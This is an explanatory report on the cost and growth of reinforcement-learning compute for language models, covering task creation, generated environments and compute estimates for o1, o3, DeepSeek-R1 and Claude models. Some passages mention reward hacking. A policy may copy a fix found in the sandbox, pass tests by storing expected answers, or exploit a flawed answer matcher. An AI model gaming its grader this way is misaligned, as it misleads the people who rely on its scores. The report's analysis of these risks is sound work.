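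Developers can spread these prices over many rollouts. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 rollouts per task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, so the compute for each task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in showing that expensive tasks are worth buying. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that a hard software task uses $10 to $1,000 of compute, although one commenter called that 10 to 100 times too low.

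On Mechanize's assumptions, a $1,000 task is used for 320 rollouts, which adds about $3.13 to the cost of each. If a person graded each rollout instead, taking half an hour at $50 an hour, grading would cost $25 per rollout, or $8,000 for the task. Automatic grading saves most of that money, but the human work that still goes into the task may cost as much as the computation.

Reusing past human work can reduce the price of creating tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, began with 450,000 proposed code changes from public projects. Software kept only resolved changes that came with tests and met other criteria, and a language model wrote the installation instructions. The software then ran the tests with and without the original programmer's fix, and kept a task only if at least one test failed without the fix, every failing test passed with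 it, and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the starting number. The process needs few new human judgments because programmers had already written the fixes and the tests.

Developers also need tasks of the right difficulty, since the policy learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all pass or all fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Testing this uses computation and can give the wrong result, because a model with a 2% success rate has a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts. If every attempt fails, the task may also be impossible, and developers may need to pay another person to check by solving it without seeing the answer. Tasks can also become too easy during training, so the long run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* permanently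 dropped any problem once the policy solved it at least 90% of the time.

Graders also need repairs. In a software task, for example, developers may forget to remove later versions of the project from the sandbox, and the policy may find the correct fix there. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for such flaws. Several interviewees considered quality control harder to expand than the supply of experts.

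張 (2026) reports in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates each leading lab spends about $1 billion a year on human training data, which includes more than reinforcement learning tasks. Alex Ratner, whose company Snorkel AI sells such data, expects people to remain involved in producing all of it for the foreseeable future.

### Generating tasks by program

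Writing a program that produces tasks is one way to lower the price per task. Zeng and colleagues built 400 such programs by hand. Each contains a question template, a generator that fills it in and a verifier that grades the answer.

Many of these environments don't need a method for solving their problems, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. To create an integration problem, the generator writes a random function and differentiates it. The policy receives only the derivative and has to find a function with that derivative. The verifier differentiates the policy's answer and checks whether the result matches. For Sudoku, the generator starts with a completed grid and hides some of the numbers. The verifier then checks the policy's grid against the rules.

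The environments also adjust their difficulty. Each starts at level 0 and adds a harder level once the policy correctly answers at least 90% of the problems at the current top level. By default, it draws problems from the four highest levels reached. In the sorting environment, a list at level d has about 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, so it grows from 3 numbers at level 0 to about 20 at level 20. When Zeng and colleagues kept the difficulty at a low level, the policy eventually mastered every problem and stopped learning.

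They tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had leveled off after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. Training it in the new environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing on the original problems for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by only 0.49 points. In a second test, with a different model of the same size, training in the environments gave a result about 2 points better than equally long training on DeepMath-103K. Both tests used small models, so they don't show how much the method would help a leading model.

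Zeng and colleagues call their environments far more cost-efficient than DeepMath-103K, but that depends partly on the price of the researchers' labor. If each environment cost $500, all 400 would cost $200,000, more than DeepMath's cost of $138,000 excluding GPU-hours. The environments' clearer advantage is that each can produce any number of new problems.

A single environment could supply unlimited problems, but training on more environments still improved performance. Models trained on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments did better on 50 others with each increase. Human work therefore grows with the variety of tasks rather than with the number of problems or rollouts.

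Zeng and colleagues also tried having leading language models write the environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without human intervention. Problems included ambiguous questions, unreliable generators and verifiers that could not handle the range of answers models produce. The method also requires tasks that a program can both create and check, and the researchers leave creative writing and open-ended research to future work.

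## How much reinforcement-learning compute has grown

Developers seldom publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. The public evidence consists of a few disclosures, some incompletely labeled charts, and outside estimates based on details such as the number of training steps. Based on this evidence, the amount has almost certainly risen steeply since late 2024, but the size of the rise is harder to establish because the figures use different units and often measure different things.

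The most common unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-3's pretraining took about 3 × 10²³. Other sources count GPU-hours, which measure how long the chips were in use rather than the amount of arithmetic they did.

### The tenfold jumps at OpenAI and xAI

In the best-known comparison, the final version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used ten times as much training compute as the final version of its predecessor, o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The figure comes from a chart of AIME scores against training compute for successive versions of both models, which OpenAI showed in the livestream that introduced o3.

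The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured, but Epoch AI argues that it almost certainly shows RL compute rather than total compute. The first version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. If the axis showed total compute and o3 used 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs at the time, that first version would have used only 10²² FLOP, a thirtieth of GPT-3's pretraining compute. A model with so little training could hardly have solved a quarter of the problems in a competition that was difficult for leading models until late 2024. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 without most of their pretraining.

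Later evidence supports this reading. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that GPT-4o and o1 both had losses of about 0.904, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a loss of 0.876. If OpenAI had put ten times as much compute into pretraining o3 as o1, the loss would probably have fallen by more than 0.002.

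*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. It also cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for "a similar leap" from Grok 3 to Grok 4, but this is a second-hand account of xAI's figures and gives no amount for either model. Two developers can each report a tenfold increase and still use very different amounts of compute.

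### DeepSeek's two figures

DeepSeek has published more than most developers, yet two very different figures circulate for the reinforcement-learning compute used on its reasoning models: 20% and 3.75% of pretraining compute.

The 20% figure is an outside estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Ege Erdil estimated for Epoch AI that R1's reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of about $1 million. That is about 20% of the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1.

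The 3.75% is a share of chip time, and it describes R1-Zero. Its 100,000 H800 GPU-hours imply about 2.7 million for pretraining.

An H800 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so R1-Zero's 100,000 H800-hours amount to at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the estimate for R1. Real training uses only part of a chip's capacity. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of text generation, and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 5% to 20%, R1-Zero's run took between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% to 2.4% of the operations in pretraining.

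The GPU-hours for R1-Zero don't include R1's reinforcement learning. But $1 million pays for 500,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. For the two models together to reach that total, R1's training would have had to use four times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's.

Erdil's estimate of the number of tokens also looks too high. Two trillion tokens spread over R1-Zero's 5.3 million graded answers would be about 377,000 tokens per answer. If answers averaged 10,000 tokens and each token took 3 × 10¹¹ operations, as Erdil's figures imply, R1-Zero's run used 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is close to the low end of the range calculated from chip time. The 20% figure was probably several times too high.

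On these numbers, R1-Zero's run used 3 to 14 times as much compute as InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage. But InstructGPT's stage used 1.6% as much compute as its pretraining, and R1-Zero's share was similar, so verifiers did not immediately make reinforcement learning a large part of training.

The choice of figure also affects estimates for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI suggested using R1 as a rough guide to o1 because the two had similar benchmark scores. If o3 used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1, Erdil's estimate would put o3 at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3. The figure for R1-Zero's run would put it at only 2 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably larger than R1 because o1 cost more to run, and a larger model would raise both estimates.

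### Strong models with small runs

Two other reasoning models from the same period scored well on benchmarks with much less reinforcement learning relative to their pretraining. Nvidia reported that reinforcement learning for one of them, the 253-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron Ultra, took 140,000 H100 GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimated this at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 30% of capacity. At the 5% to 20% it assumes elsewhere for reinforcement learning, the estimate would be 2.5 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

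Either way, the stage used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, even though it took 40% more GPU-hours than R1-Zero's run. Nvidia had started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 13 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. A small share can therefore reflect a large pretraining run rather than a short reinforcement-learning run.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had a far smaller run. It lasted 90 steps, with eight answers to each of 64 problems per step, or 46,080 answers in all. That is fewer than a fifth of the 256,000 rollouts used for InstructGPT. Epoch AI assumed an average answer of 10,000 tokens, for a total of about 460 million tokens, and applied the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token:

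6 × 14 billion parameters × 460 million tokens ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. The average length is a guess based on a chart, but doubling it would still leave the total below 10²⁰ FLOP.

Good benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning a model has had. But both developers had an advantage, because before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned their models on written reasoning from models already trained that way. Nvidia used answers from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. Their runs show how little compute a developer may need to catch up with existing models, but are weaker evidence of how much it would need to surpass them.

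### Epoch AI's forecast

In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning and that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." R1-Zero's chip time, worth about $200,000 at $2 per hour, falls within that range.

Epoch AI could not tell whether Amodei meant a particular model or a hypothetical one. Amodei presumably also had to guess at other companies' spending from Anthropic's own. His remark is reasonable evidence that the stage was cheap at the start of 2025, but not that spending had risen tenfold. He added that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

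In May 2025 Epoch AI asked how long such growth could last. A reinforcement-learning stage can grow quickly while it is a small part of training, because a developer can move chips to it from other work. Once it is as large as the biggest training runs, it can grow only as fast as those runs do. Epoch AI estimated that the biggest runs grow about fourfold per year, whereas reinforcement-learning compute grew tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3.

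The forecast was that if the leading models were then near R1's level, and RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. If the size of the largest runs is held at 10²⁶ FLOP, RL compute would have to grow 167-fold from Erdil's figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.2 tenfold jumps. That would take 7 to 11 months, putting the date between December 2025 and April 2026.

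Starting from R1-Zero's measured run, the same calculation requires 3.1 to 3.7 jumps, or 9 to 19 months, which puts the date between February and December 2026. The lower starting figure delays the date only a little because the assumed growth is so fast.

Epoch AI also listed reasons why growth might stop sooner. Developers might run out of suitable problems, or find that reasoning skills do not carry over well from mathematics and code to other subjects. They might also need many side experiments to learn which problems and reward models work, which would make the full cost of a reasoning model much higher than the cost of its final run.

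### What happened next

The tenfold pace does not seem to have lasted through 2025. Epoch AI later concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier model. If so, GPT-5's reinforcement learning used less compute than GPT-4.5's whole training run, so it had not yet reached the scale of the largest runs.

OpenAI could in principle have closed the gap by giving GPT-5 much more post-training, but Epoch AI argues that this was difficult to do quickly. A larger post-training stage needs a lot of testing, which takes time and compute, and high-quality data that people have to design and collect. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to release a model soon.

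In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that the labs were "laser focused" on scaling compute for reinforcement learning, and credited that increase with major gains in capability. Their account is evidence that this compute was growing, but not of what share of training it had reached.

The highest published share from 2026 is for Composer 2.5, which the programming-software company Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went to Cursor's own post-training and reinforcement learning. If that total includes Moonshot's original training, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot (0.85/0.15).

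Creeta (2026), in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, traces the 85% figure to a launch graphic that combined reinforcement learning with "additional Composer training". For the previous version, Composer 2, Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of code before starting reinforcement learning. The 85% would include any similar stage for Composer 2.5, so it is only an upper limit on reinforcement learning's share. Cursor is also unusual because it started from another developer's model and did not do the original pretraining itself.

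Pretraining has also improved quickly. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's pretraining loss stayed at 0.279 for three Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. Better algorithms explain much of the drop, so it does not show how much pretraining compute grew. But if developers increased compute for both pretraining and RL, RL compute could have grown a lot without its share of training compute changing much.

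Epoch AI describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin. It also thinks developers have probably learned to get considerably more from the same compute since o1 and o3, which complicates comparisons over time. A 2026 run could therefore train a model further than a 2025 run without using more operations.

Epoch AI correctly predicted that RL compute would soon stop growing tenfold every few months. Its prediction of when RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs is harder to judge, because the leading labs do not publish how much of their training compute goes to RL. The evidence suggests that RL had not caught up by the time of GPT-5, and a disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 limits how large the RL stage can have been in many later models.

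### Anthropic's 10²⁶ FLOP disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for regulating AI developers.

Press reports differ on who made the statement. 机器之心 and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) attribute it to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, and 机器之心 says he made it in a post on X. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes it to Kaplan's article of the same day.

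It is safer to attribute the original statement to McCandlish than to Kaplan. On the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov quotes the phrase "Most of the Claude models we released this year" and links it to McCandlish's post. 机器之心 attributes a related argument to Kaplan, that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Kaplan may have made both points, since backslashN (2026), who started the LessWrong discussion, credits the original statement to the article in *backslashN's Shortform*.

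According to backslashN, McCandlish also clarified that the total includes post-training and reinforcement learning, so pretraining and RL together used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for the models it covers. RL used less than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it made up half of the total, and less than 5 × 10²⁴ if it made up 5%.

Even that smaller limit is 70 to 280 times the size of R1-Zero's run, so the disclosure is compatible with very large growth in RL compute since the start of 2025. It is also compatible with a modest RL stage, because it sets no minimum. Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, and McCandlish expects the change to bring more Claude models under regulation, according to IT之家. Some of the totals therefore probably lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

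A limit on operations only loosely limits spending. Suppose a model uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning. On H800 chips at $2 per hour, with the utilization rates that Epoch AI assumes, pretraining would cost about $80 million to $190 million and reinforcement learning about $140 million to $560 million. At the midpoints of the utilization ranges, 25% for pretraining and 12.5% for reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would take two-thirds of the chip time despite using only half the operations. Newer chips would lower both costs. A developer can thus spend the hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning that Amodei foresaw and still keep a model below 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

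The statement covers only "most" models, so it leaves out some, possibly the strongest. Nesov thinks it is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, used less. These are an outsider's inferences from prices and loss curves. Nesov also notes that Anthropic did not specify the numerical precision of the operations, which matters because chips can do more operations per second at lower precision.

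According to a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. The model's reinforcement learning must have cost less than that total, which fits Amodei's description of the stage as cheap at the time.

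These totals also leave out the experiments that precede a final run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, but its longest run took only 100,000. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A developer's total reinforcement-learning compute could therefore grow much faster than the amount used for any one model.

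### The figures compared

This table lists the main figures. FLOP figures calculated from GPU-hours depend on an assumption about how fully the chips were used.

| Model | Figure | Type of source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 1.6% of pretraining | Developer's disclosure | Includes some further training on pretraining text |
| o1 to o3 | Tenfold increase | Reading of OpenAI's chart | No starting amount |
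| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | Roughly tenfold increase | Second-hand account of xAI's figures | No starting amount |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, 3.75% of pretraining chip time | Developer's disclosure | Between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.1 × 10²² FLOP, depending on chip use |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP, 20% of pretraining | Estimate by Epoch AI | Probably several times too high |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, about 10²³ FLOP, under 1% of pretraining | Nvidia's hours, converted by Epoch AI | Chip use; the model also learned from R1's answers |
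| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10²⁰ FLOP, under 0.01% of pretraining | Estimate by Epoch AI from disclosed steps | Answer length; the model also learned from o3-mini's answers |
| GPT-5 | Less total compute than GPT-4.5 | Estimate by Epoch AI | No separate figure for reinforcement learning |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% of total compute for Cursor's own training | Second-hand account of Cursor's graphic | Includes other training besides reinforcement learning |
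| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ FLOP in total | Anthropic's statement, through press reports | Models not named and no separate figure for reinforcement learning |

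## Whether automatic grading explains the growth

Reinforcement-learning runs became much longer at about the time developers began training against verifiers. In December 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, argued that verifiers made the longer runs possible.

*2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) treats supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as short stages. Karpathy thinks RLVR could run for much longer because its rewards are objective and a model cannot game them. The long runs improved capabilities a lot for their cost, so developers used compute for them that they had intended for pretraining. Willison (2025), in *2025*, quotes Karpathy's conclusion that the models of that year were about the same size as before but had "a lot longer RL runs".

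A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, so developers have to stop the run or retrain the reward model. A verifier applies the same rule throughout training. If the answers it accepts are still mostly correct late in the run, further training can improve the policy. But developers will pay for that training only if the improvement is worth the cost of the compute, so even a perfect grader would not lead to large runs if policies stopped improving after a few hundred updates.

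The lengths of early runs fit the argument. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the Llama 2 chat models were both trained with 512 rollouts per update, but R1-Zero's run had 10,400 updates, while the final reinforcement-learning stage for Llama 2 had at most 400.

Karpathy's claim that models cannot game the rewards is too strong, since a verifier with three Fibonacci tests will accept a function that only stores the three expected answers. The argument needs only the weaker claim that a verifier's errors stay rare enough for long training to keep improving the model. That seems to have been true of much of the training on mathematics, but it may not be true of every task.

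### Cheap grades and lasting grades

Automatic grading could have allowed longer runs because each grade is cheap or because the grades stay accurate for longer. Comparing verifiers with human graders cannot separate these causes, because both price and accuracy differ. Comparing verifiers with reward models is more informative, because reward models are already cheap to run. In the cost estimate for 15.2 million grades, switching from a reward model to a verifier saved an amount equal to about 1% of the cost of generating the answers.

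Reward models made grades cheap before RL compute took off. InstructGPT used one in 2022, but reinforcement learning was still a very small part of its training. Cheap AI-generated labels did not lead to obviously longer runs either. This suggests that the growth depended more on grades staying accurate as training continued than on their price.

The two causes are connected, however, because keeping a reward model accurate costs money. Collecting a million new comparisons during a run would cost more than three times as much as R1-Zero's chip time. A verifier stays accurate without that expense or the wait for annotators.

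### Why the growth began when it did

Answer keys and software tests are much older than language models, so their existence cannot explain why RL compute began to grow rapidly in late 2024 rather than several years earlier. A likely reason is that pretrained models had become good enough to learn from this kind of grading.

A verifier gives the policy nothing to learn from if every rollout fails. Suppose a developer samples 16 answers per question, as DeepSeek did, and the model has the same chance of success on every question. At a success rate of 15.6%, R1-Zero's starting score on AIME, about 93% of the groups contain both passing and failing answers. At 0.1%, only 1.6% do, so a model that weak needs almost 60 times as many rollouts for each useful group, even if grading an answer takes the same compute and is equally accurate.

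In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting model matters. They used chess because they could control all the training data and check every move exactly. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, then fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play that served as reasoning. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the models attempted chess puzzles and earned a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution.

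The researchers combined different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning in 36 ways, using models of four sizes. The results fit this formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles that the model solves on a single attempt, and C is its RL compute. L is its pretraining loss, N is its number of parameters and T is its number of pretraining tokens. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

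For example, suppose a weakly pretrained model solves 20% of the puzzles at the reference amount of RL compute and gains 4 points from each tenfold increase, while a better-pretrained model solves 40% and gains 8 points. With ten times as much RL compute, the scores would be 24% and 48%, so the better model would gain more from the same additional training.

Models with lower pretraining loss tended to reach higher final scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL compute and 0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Models pretrained on more data also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and the correlation between this gain and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens was 0.84. All of these models trained against the same exact verifier, so the grader cannot account for the differences between them.

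Reinforcement learning also had limits that the grader did not remove. Training raised the share of puzzles that models solved in one attempt, but in the larger models it barely changed the share that they solved at least once in 16 attempts. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made very unlikely correct moves more likely, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

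The chess results suggest another reason for RL compute to grow. Shen and colleagues found that the best share of compute for RL rises with the total budget, going from 5% to 32% over the range they tested for a model with 20 million parameters. Developers with growing budgets should therefore have moved some compute to RL even if grading had not changed. But such a gradual shift is much smaller than a tenfold increase in four months.

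The formula describes small models whose scores were still rising steadily, and it will fail as scores approach a maximum. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, each pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Although this model is far smaller than a leading one, the result makes it more plausible that the longer runs of 2025 required better pretraining and did not merely coincide with it.

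### A budget that started near zero

Increasing reinforcement-learning compute costs little when it starts from almost nothing, as the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, an analysis of OpenAI's published charts. He gives the example of a developer whose reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining. The table continues that example through three tenfold increases.

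| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5 times |

The first tenfold increase adds 9% to the total, so it could be worthwhile even if it improves the model only modestly. The third multiplies the total by 5.5, so a developer would need far better returns to justify it.

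Ord notes that a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests the model used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close, though this is a guess because they do not publish the figures. If it is right, the easiest part of the growth was nearly over within about a year of o1's release.

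The small starting budget helps explain why growth was so fast and why it could not continue at the same pace, but not why developers chose to spend more. RLHF also used a tiny share of training compute, so developers could have increased it tenfold for little money. They had less reason to if the reward model would have stopped giving accurate scores.

### Longer reasoning and the returns to training

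The models also began to write much longer chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model produces before its answer. This directly increases RL compute. If rollouts become 30 times longer, generating the same number takes at least 30 times as much compute. An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so the compute needed for grading hardly changes.

Longer reasoning also provides much of the benefit. Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When both models used the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for those tokens every time someone uses the model.

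The explanation from long chains of thought overlaps with the one from automatic grading, though. Karpathy describes models developing reasoning strategies on their own when trained on automatically verifiable rewards. On this account, automatic grading led to longer reasoning, which made training runs more expensive and more useful.

Ord also estimates how efficiently reinforcement learning turns compute into higher scores, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. In one, about 100 times as much inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer questions) raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. In the other, about 100 times as much RL compute raises it from about 33% to about 66%.

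Scores therefore rose about 30 points with each tenfold increase in inference compute, and about half as much with each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning (RL) compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute but four in RL compute. This is how Ord concludes that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

The figure is rounded. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold increases in compute is 16.5 points each, so a 60-point gain would take 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much compute. A later OpenAI chart of the training of o1 and o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies about 7,400 times as much compute for the same gain. Small errors in reading the charts change these multiples a lot, but both charts show a moderate gain from each tenfold increase in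 RL compute.

Ord offers two further checks of the rule, under which a tenfold increase in RL training compute should equal roughly a threefold increase in inference compute. On a chart of performance against tokens used, o3 matched o1 with about a third as many tokens, as the rule predicts for a model with ten times as much RL compute. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3. OpenAI has not published that figure, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

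Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data are too limited for a firm estimate. Outsiders were reading slopes from a few points on charts without the original axis numbers, and they did not know other details that can affect the results. Epoch AI also argued that better algorithms can make the curve steeper. In one published comparison, a newer training method produced a slope more than twice that of DeepSeek's algorithm, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the budget, and later models probably trained on better and more varied tasks.

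In its reply, Epoch AI also questions how long the extra cost of inference lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. It still agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs productively.

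Ord's estimate is compatible with Karpathy's claim that RLVR offered a lot of capability for the money, as long as the RL stage is small. Suppose a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15 points on a benchmark. That is excellent value if it raises the total cost of training by 9%, but much worse value if it multiplies the cost by 5.5. Developers may have expanded RL because it was good value for money, which depended on how little of it they had done before.

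### A ceiling under a fixed verifier

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* provides the most detailed public evidence on long runs. Its researchers compared many training methods and combined the best choices into one called ScaleRL, which they used for their 100,000-GPU-hour run. They describe the results with a saturating curve, one that flattens as compute increases:

R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

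R₀ is the pass rate near the start of training, and R_C is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

If R₀ is 20%, A is 61% and B is 2, the pass rate is 40.5% after C_mid hours. It rises to 52.8% after twice as many hours, 58.6% after four times as many and 60.4% after eight times as many. The last doubling of compute adds less than two percentage points.

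The researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of training, with 16 answers to each problem. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the other 50,000, and the results closely matched the prediction. This supports Karpathy's claim that long runs against a verifier can keep raising the score without collapsing. It also means that running the same method for longer brings smaller and smaller gains.

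The ceiling is specific to the combination of model, problems and training method. ScaleRL's estimated ceiling was 61%, with an error of about 2 percentage points. The other methods in the comparison had lower ceilings, even though they trained on the same kind of problem with the same kind of grader.

Numerical precision is one example. Reinforcement-learning systems often use one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update compares those probabilities, so small discrepancies can distort it. In an early version of the ScaleRL method, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The same change made little difference in the finished method for the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because other components already limited the effect of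 the discrepancies.

The fastest infrastructure setup reached a similar ceiling with less compute because it reduced idle time. Some GPUs kept generating answers while others updated the model, and the generating GPUs received new parameters as soon as they were ready. Training runs that used some other design choices became unstable after about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, which would have prevented a long run no matter how accurate the grader was.

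Developers could also raise the ceiling by allowing longer outputs or using a larger model. Increasing the maximum output from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one-sixth as much RL compute. Automatic grading let the researchers run all of these experiments, but it did not determine the size of the gains.

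A verifier also graded the 1,000 held-out problems, so the pass rate on them could have risen if the policy had learned to exploit a flaw in the answer matcher. The curve therefore shows how the proxy changed with compute, and the true objective may have changed differently. In runs with smaller batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-out pass rate kept rising. This may reflect limited generalization rather than verifier errors, but in either case a rising pass rate is incomplete evidence of a better model.

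### Equal pretraining loss, unequal capability

A comparison in an article Anthropic published in December 2026 appears to separate the effects of reinforcement learning and pretraining. Kaplan used it to argue that pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of a model's capability. The table gives the figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the article. The scores come from a capability index called AECI.

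| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

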